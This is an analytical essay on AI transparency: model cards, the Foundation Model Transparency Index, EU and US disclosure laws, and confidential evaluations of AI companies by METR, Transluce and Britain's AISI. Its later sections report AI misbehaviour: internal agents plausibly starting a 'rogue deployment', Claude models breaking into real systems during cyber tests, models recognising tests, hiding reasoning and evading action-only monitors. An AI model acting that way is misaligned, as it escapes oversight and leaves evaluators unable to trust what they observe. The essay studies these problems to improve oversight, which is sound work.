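Companies that release models without publishing a paper face no reviewers, so what they disclose depends largely on custom. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, several of them at Google, proposed the model card, a short document that lists a model's intended uses, test results and known weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish longer documents called system cards, which also cover safety tests and the safeguards around the model.

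The developer decides when to publish a model card and, as Amodei admitted about Anthropic's own publications, what to leave out. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google was significantly late with the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and that British lawmakers questioned whether the company had kept its public promises. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

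The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, tried to set a firmer standard for AI in October 2024. As Hatta explains, its Open Source AI Definition requires developers to release the weights and all the code used to train and run the system, and to describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They don't have to release the data itself, which they often have no right to republish.

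The Software Freedom Conservancy objects that the definition doesn't let others reproduce how the developer built the system, because a similar dataset is not the same as the original. Some members of the Debian project think most models that meet the definition would fail Debian's own rules. But a definition that required the data itself would exclude any model trained on private medical records, even if its developer disclosed everything else.

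Compliance with the compromise is also hard to check. A reader can see in a minute whether a developer has released a dataset, but to be sure that a description of the data is detailed enough, they would have to hire skilled people and train a model from it. This has hardly mattered so far for the best-known models, because none of those that Mozilla examined met the data requirement.

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts releases into three classes, which in ascending order are Open Model, Open Tooling and Open Science. Open Science requires the raw training data, intermediate checkpoints and log files. Users can therefore see when a developer has opened its tools but not its data, which is more informative than an argument about whether the model is "open". However, a developer that doesn't want a high rating loses nothing by ignoring the framework.

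### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. The indicators cover the resources used to build the company's main model, the model itself and how people use it. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted their own reports. The team scored the other six on public information, which it gathered with the help of an AI agent and reviewed by hand.

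The average score on the Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. It was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it and to give outside parties such as auditors access to the data. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. They disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they did to reduce those risks.

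Roughly two thirds of the fall of 17 to 18 points in the average came from a change in the companies assessed. The nine companies assessed in both 2024 and 2025 saw their average fall from about 55 to 49. The five that dropped out had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four newcomers averaged about 22 in 2025.

The six-point drop doesn't exactly measure a loss of disclosure, because Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and made several stricter. A company that published the same information in both years could have lost points. Among individual companies, Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29, while IBM gained about 31. Mistral had written its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and companies that write their own reports score considerably higher.

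Changes in particular companies' behavior are better evidence of decline. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that AI21 Labs, which still came third, disclosed the computation, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Google, OpenAI, Amazon and three others earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

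Publishing weights doesn't guarantee a high score. DeepSeek scored 32, and according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the company was judged on R1, the model described in *Nature*. Peer reviewers had asked mainly about how R1 worked and how DeepSeek had tested it. The Index also covers matters such as energy, labour and how customers use a model, so a company can answer the reviewers well and still score poorly.

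The edition of December 2025 is the latest on the Index's website, so there are no comparable scores for the models of 2026.

### Three laws

The European Union, California and New York have made some disclosure compulsory. Their laws differ mainly in who gets the information and what a company may hold back:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public receives | A summary of the training data | The company's safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | The company's safety framework and a report on each new frontier model |
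| Officials receive | Technical documents on request, and reports of serious incidents for the riskiest models | Incident reports, usually within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Company may hold back | Trade secrets from the public and business customers | Trade secrets and security-sensitive details in published documents | Much the same as in California |
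| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Position in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025 for new models, and enforcement since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The European law covers general-purpose models of many sizes. Their developers must keep technical documents, including details of the model's size, architecture, training process and energy use, and give them to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. OpenAI could therefore tell the AI Office everything about a model's architecture, comply fully with this duty, and still get no points for it on the Transparency Index.

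Companies that build a general-purpose model into their own products receive a separate set of documents about its abilities and limits. Developers don't have to prepare either set if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. They must still publish a summary of the training data.

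In the European Commission's template for summarizing training data, companies list the large public datasets they used and, for text collected from the web, the 10% of domain names that supplied the most content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. A newspaper could find its website in the summary, but a novelist probably couldn't find a book that came from a private collection. Nobody could rebuild the dataset from the summary, because it omits the individual documents and the exact mix of sources.

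Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the developer's interface or to the source code, so officials no longer have to rely on developers' documentation. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the documentation duties. Four months of enforcement is too short to show how much the fines have changed companies' behaviour.

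California's law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. If they redact a published document, they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the full version for five years. The state's emergency office receives incident reports, which are exempt from public records requests.

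The duty to follow a published framework gives outsiders something to check. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with a high ability to hack. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. But the dispute also shows companies that they can avoid trouble by promising less or by promising it vaguely.

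New York's law is similar, but it gives companies less time to report incidents and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies. A fine of $1 million is small for a company with $500 million in revenue and trivial for the largest AI companies. The European limit of 3% of turnover is far higher, at €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

### Why people follow some rules and not others

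Nobody has tested the separate effects of a named recipient, a penalty and an item that is easy to check. Rules with one of these features often have another, and authors and companies have some choice over which rules they accept. Still, the cases above differ enough to suggest what each feature contributes.

A named recipient who asks precise questions can get answers without legal power. When the Index's researchers first asked companies for reports in 2024, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, according to Wan and colleagues. A year later far fewer replied. Those that didn't reply risked only losing points, which is a small risk for a company that already expects a low score.

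Penalties change only the behavior they punish. NeurIPS rejects papers that lack a checklist, so authors attach one, but it doesn't reject papers for a "No" answer, so authors can still withhold code. STOC can enforce its video requirement because anyone can see whether the file arrived, but receiving the file doesn't ensure that the author understands the proof. Legislators face the same problem, since a state can easily fine a company for not publishing a safety framework but will have much more trouble proving that the framework was too weak.

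Easy checking seems to help even without a serious penalty, at least when compliance takes little effort. Hardware reporting at NeurIPS is the best example, since a reviewer can see at a glance whether the paper names a processor. The advice to list software was almost as easy to follow, but reviewers had to open the code to see whether authors had followed it. Full training data is easy to check for but very hard to provide, which may be why only IBM described its data well enough to replicate.

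This gives some support to the complaint that checklists reward form-filling. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution", since someone who had invented their results could complete it as easily as an honest researcher. Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier study of more than 10,000 submissions, in which papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often and some authors gave the same answer to every question. Good papers may earn more "yes" answers honestly, but an author who noticed the pattern would have a reason to exaggerate.

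Defenders of checklists often point to medicine. Pineau and colleagues mention the World Health Organization's surgical checklist, which has been linked to fewer deaths and complications. But a surgical team goes through the list aloud in the operating room, while it can still fetch missing blood or avoid operating on the wrong knee. A researcher usually fills in a conference checklist alone, after the experiments are over. Requiring a checklist may also fail to bring the benefits linked to it. A 2014 study found no significant fall in deaths or complications after Ontario's hospitals adopted surgical checklists under a provincial reporting rule.

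A form can still be useful if somebody acts on the answers. At NeurIPS in 2019, about 40% of authors said they had supplied code with their first submission, and at least one reviewer confirmed it for 71.5% of those papers. Reviewers may have overlooked the code in some of the rest, but nobody could have made the comparison without the authors' answers. EMNLP published its checklists, which allowed Jinnath and Zhao to find the contradictions. Authors also have more reason to take care when they know that strangers will read their answers.

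AI could make such checks routine. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a system in which authors declare which results their code and data should reproduce, and under what conditions. An AI agent then follows their instructions, reports which results it could not verify, and drafts questions for the authors where their files don't match their declarations. Authors who tick "yes" without preparing the code would soon be asked about it. But the agent must work within the conference's budget, so it can check a small experiment much more thoroughly than the training of a large model.

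## Whether confidential inspections produce findings others can trust

Evaluators inside an AI company judge models and documents that their readers may never see, unlike conference reviewers, who judge the same paper that everyone else will read. Readers must therefore decide how far to trust the evaluators. METR published several such assessments in 2026, and they are the best record so far of what the public can learn from confidential inspections.

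### METR's findings in 2026

METR's first Frontier Risk Report appeared in May and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how staff used those models. Some of this information came from the questionnaire that Cotra later described as too restrictive. METR concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human knowing.

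METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which non-public evidence could appear in the public version. The companies did not control METR's conclusions. The main conclusion was unflattering, so the arrangement can produce unfavorable findings. But all four companies had volunteered, and a developer that expected a worse result could have declined to take part.

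METR has also criticised a single company by name. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR had seen more than the public had. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. METR tried to mark where its conclusions relied on this material.

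METR's verdict on Anthropic's August report was slightly more favourable. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that as of July there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

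A reader who can't see those examples still learns which conclusion they support. The reassurance also goes out of date quickly. It depended on what models could do in July, and Anthropic released a newer model less than three weeks after the review appeared.

On 5 November METR published its most detailed examination of a single company, an estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that the evaluators could share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

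A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence could be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. The redactions therefore matter more than they would if the evidence were clear, because readers have to rely on METR's summary when other experts might have found a better reading.

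### Believing a conclusion without its evidence

A confidential report that a company's models pose little risk is weak evidence if the evaluator would often report the same thing when the risk was serious. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the models pose a serious risk, and an evaluator with private access then reports that the risk is low. Assume the evaluator would report this 95% of the time if the risk were low, and would overlook or play down a serious risk 20% of the time. The reader's estimate should then fall from 20% to 5%. If the evaluator would overlook or play down a serious risk 80% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 17%.

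METR's record is some help in choosing between these figures. It has publicly called a company's argument inadequate, which an evaluator eager to please would avoid doing. But it also doubted that the available methods would reveal a higher risk, and poor methods can make an honest evaluator miss a serious risk as often as timidity would.

Readers can also compare the public and private accounts where they overlap. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, described it as more likely too high than too low, and said that a speed-up of more than two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators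 implied a factor of 1.97.

The public sentence was true but not very informative. A year's progress takes ten months at a factor of 1.2, about six months and three days at 1.97, and six months at 2. A reader of the public report could not tell whether Anthropic was near the bottom or the top of that range. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more useful, and Anthropic could have written that without revealing anything about how it trains models.

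Readers have a harder time allowing for what a company leaves out altogether. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, an outside commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz trusts the report only on the assumption that Anthropic did not omit the worst. The assumption has some support, because Anthropic admits in the report to embarrassing episodes, including one in which agents had unrestricted and unmonitored access to sensitive resources. A company determined to look good would probably have left that out. But a company can also admit to some faults and still hide worse ones.

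Jurkovic and colleagues could test the assumption only partly, because they worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could identify omissions from the public version but not from the internal one.

A company may also leave things out because it doesn't know about them. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR came across a set that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other case as serious.

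METR's involvement led to this discovery before METR had published anything about it. Having to hand over records makes a company look through them, so inspection is useful even when the results stay private. The final reassurance is weaker because Claude was judging the conduct of Claude models, in more transcripts than people could read, and outsiders can't repeat the search.

### What the companies agreed to

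In September, Amodei promised that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". A month later, Reuters reported that both companies feared embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals and had been asking privately for safeguards. One proposal was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work. Another would prevent anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

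Having observers present or limiting evaluators to one company at a time would protect secrets but weaken the inspection. Observers would get in the way of the private conversations with staff that the AI Evaluator Forum letter asked for. Limiting evaluators to one company at a time would make it harder to do comparisons across companies like METR's in May, and would further strain the small supply of qualified people.

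*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, according to Reuters' sources, who also said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports, and that it usually removes secret details and lets evaluators disclose large cuts. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports from new evaluators while they learn how its models work.

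Anthropic's reply does not fit all of METR's experience. METR had worked with Anthropic for some time, yet Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed no conclusions while the company checked the review. METR had begun that review before Anthropic announced its new programme, and it expected different terms in future.

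The new terms are considerably better. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic announced access for a six-person METR team on 15 October. The team can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, with company hardware and office space, and Anthropic has no veto over its risk analysis. In September, Anthropic had already named a commercial evaluator that it pays, Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture.

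In November, OpenAI agreed to pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal calculations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six weeks there, which begin in early December. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own tests are good at detecting deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating at the task. The terms are close to what OpenAI described to Reuters, but they differ from Anthropic's arrangement with METR in several ways:

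| | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A handful of models with their full written reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents. OpenAI decides on further requests | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessors |
| Payment | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment | None, though Anthropic has provided access and tokens |
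| Control over conclusions | Transluce | METR |
| Control over evidence | OpenAI can ask to redact intellectual property and other non-public information | Anthropic can redact any non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about cuts | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended significantly on what was cut |

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* confirms that METR takes no payment for its assessments. An unpaid evaluator doesn't risk losing a future contract by reporting critical findings, but it still depends on the company for access.

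Altman had welcomed the idea of giving evaluators "employee-level" access, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. The pilot is meant to lead to a broader assessment in early 2027, so OpenAI may still provide that access. In the meantime, Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This term is useful because it lets readers take into account refusals that would otherwise stay private.

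Under the worst restriction, Transluce can test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish any results about it. METR's warning in May was about agents working inside AI companies, so this restriction could keep a similar finding from the public. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee, which is independent of OpenAI's managers and could act on a bad result. But if the committee said nothing, the public would have to assume that the result was good or that the committee had dealt with it.

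Voluntary access can also end without a dispute over terms. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AISI in early September. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that AISI would not get new models from either company. Anthropic turned away AISI, an experienced evaluator, at about the time it was promising to give more evaluators access.

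### Trusting an evaluator's honesty but not its judgement

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the debate has focused too much on verifying companies' claims. The claims are mostly too vague to verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, wants outside investigators to behave more like scientists, proposing possible dangers and then looking for evidence of them.

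They should then publish as much of that evidence as possible. Cotra accepts that other researchers will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but a report should let those researchers form their own judgement on difficult scientific questions instead of relying on the evaluators'. Suppose an evaluator reads 400 transcripts and finds three in which an agent switched off a safety monitor. If the evaluator publishes those three, readers have to trust that they are real and that the other 397 contained nothing similar. If the evaluator reports only that "monitoring is adequate", readers have to accept the evaluator's view of what matters, how serious the three cases were and how many would be too many.

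Cotra gives three reasons for this standard:

1. Companies could copy one another's safety methods. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to exchange details in private, so they learn mainly from published work, which is rarely detailed enough.
2. Scientists outside the companies could help to set safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but would gain much less than company staff from moving faster.
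3. Experts could judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only a verdict, a company can choose a friendly one and nobody will notice.

The third reason matters most while companies choose their own evaluators. A careless investigation and a careful one can both end with "the risk is low", and readers could tell them apart only by their evidence and methods.

Cotra's example of the standard is METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face. METR published an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code, and Cotra thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the incident about as well as she can. But six weeks after her essay, METR published the assessment of Anthropic's research speed without most of its best evidence. Evidence transparency seems easiest to achieve when investigating past accidents and hardest when assessing the methods that give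 a company its lead.

The Brookings Institution has made the related argument that access is not evidence. A company can truthfully announce that evaluators had six weeks with its models without telling the public anything about how safe the models are. Evaluators with excellent access may still look in the wrong place. They may also find something important that is then redacted, which is the failure that concerns Cotra. A company therefore deserves little credit for granting access until the evaluator has published something that depended on it.

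Companies could reduce the need for trust without revealing their secrets immediately. An evaluator could publish its redacted report with a hash of the full version, the kind of digital fingerprint that Gensyn used for its training run. Once the secrets were out of date, the company could release the full report, and anyone could check it against the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten it. An evaluator that expected this would have more reason to summarise the hidden evidence fairly.

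### When models recognise a test

Even complete access and full publication would not help much if a model behaved well only while someone was examining it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August report that METR reviewed, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, and an inspector gives it 300 test tasks. If the model can't tell that they are tests, the inspector has only a 5% chance of seeing no misbehaviour (0.99³⁰⁰). If the model recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those, its rate of misbehaviour in the tests drops to 0.1%, and the chance of seeing none rises to 74%. Even if the inspector published every transcript, readers would be misled too.

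Transluce found in August that models tend to be more cautious with people they identify as employees of AI labs. This is a particular problem for embedded evaluators, because they work at company desks on company systems and a model may well identify them as staff. Their tests could then show more caution than a customer would see. Evaluators could vary the user's apparent identity and compare the results, if the company lets them.

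Claude's break-ins involved the opposite mistake. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to real systems. A model that is sure it is in a test may therefore do harm it would otherwise avoid, and an inspector needs to establish more than good behaviour in obvious tests.

Records of ordinary work would help, but the transcripts promised to Transluce come from earlier training and evaluation runs. METR's wider access at Anthropic is a more promising way to get records of ordinary work.

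Reading a model's reasoning is also becoming a less reliable way to tell whether it suspects a test. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. AISI also told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), and recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

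AISI concludes that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. The full written reasoning that OpenAI is giving Transluce is therefore useful now, but it may be less useful by the larger assessment in 2027. Studying a model's internal calculations, as Goodfire does, would not depend on what the model writes, but it needs much deeper access than reading transcripts.

Evidence transparency has a drawback here, because future models may learn to recognise tests from published ones. Evaluators could publish old tests in full and keep those still in use private. Readers would get the evidence late, but they would also learn little from a test that every model recognises.

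### Government tests without public results

A government can compel a company to cooperate, and the company can't choose a more lenient government to inspect it. The European Commission has had such powers since August. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release.

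The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their launch. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

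In September, Ruberry reported that the government had not published the AI testing framework and that a cross-party letter had asked for it. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Secret testing can still prevent harm. If officials find that a model helps people make a biological weapon and stop its release, the public is safer even if it never hears about the test. Government testers may also know about threats they could not describe to METR or Transluce. Some results, such as the exact prompts that produced dangerous instructions, should stay secret.

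But outsiders can learn very little from the release of a model that has been through such a process. The testers may have found nothing wrong, or had too little time, or found a problem that someone above them decided to overlook. When officials block a model, outsiders can't tell a well-founded decision from a political favour to a competitor. A reader of METR's redacted reports at least knows the conclusion, who reached it and whether missing evidence affected it.

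American bank supervision is also secretive, but less so. Examiners give each bank a confidential rating, but the criteria for the ratings are public and banks must publish their accounts. These disclosures were not enough to warn customers of Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023. Supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against the bank, about three times the average for similar banks, and depositors did not know about them. Seven weeks after the collapse, the Federal Reserve published a review in which it released confidential material and criticised its own supervisors.

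The US government could publish more details of its AI tests without helping attackers. It could name each model and version, give the test dates and the kinds of danger it tested for, and say whether it asked for changes before release. It could also publish its criteria for blocking a model and, after a failure, the full record of what its testers had known.
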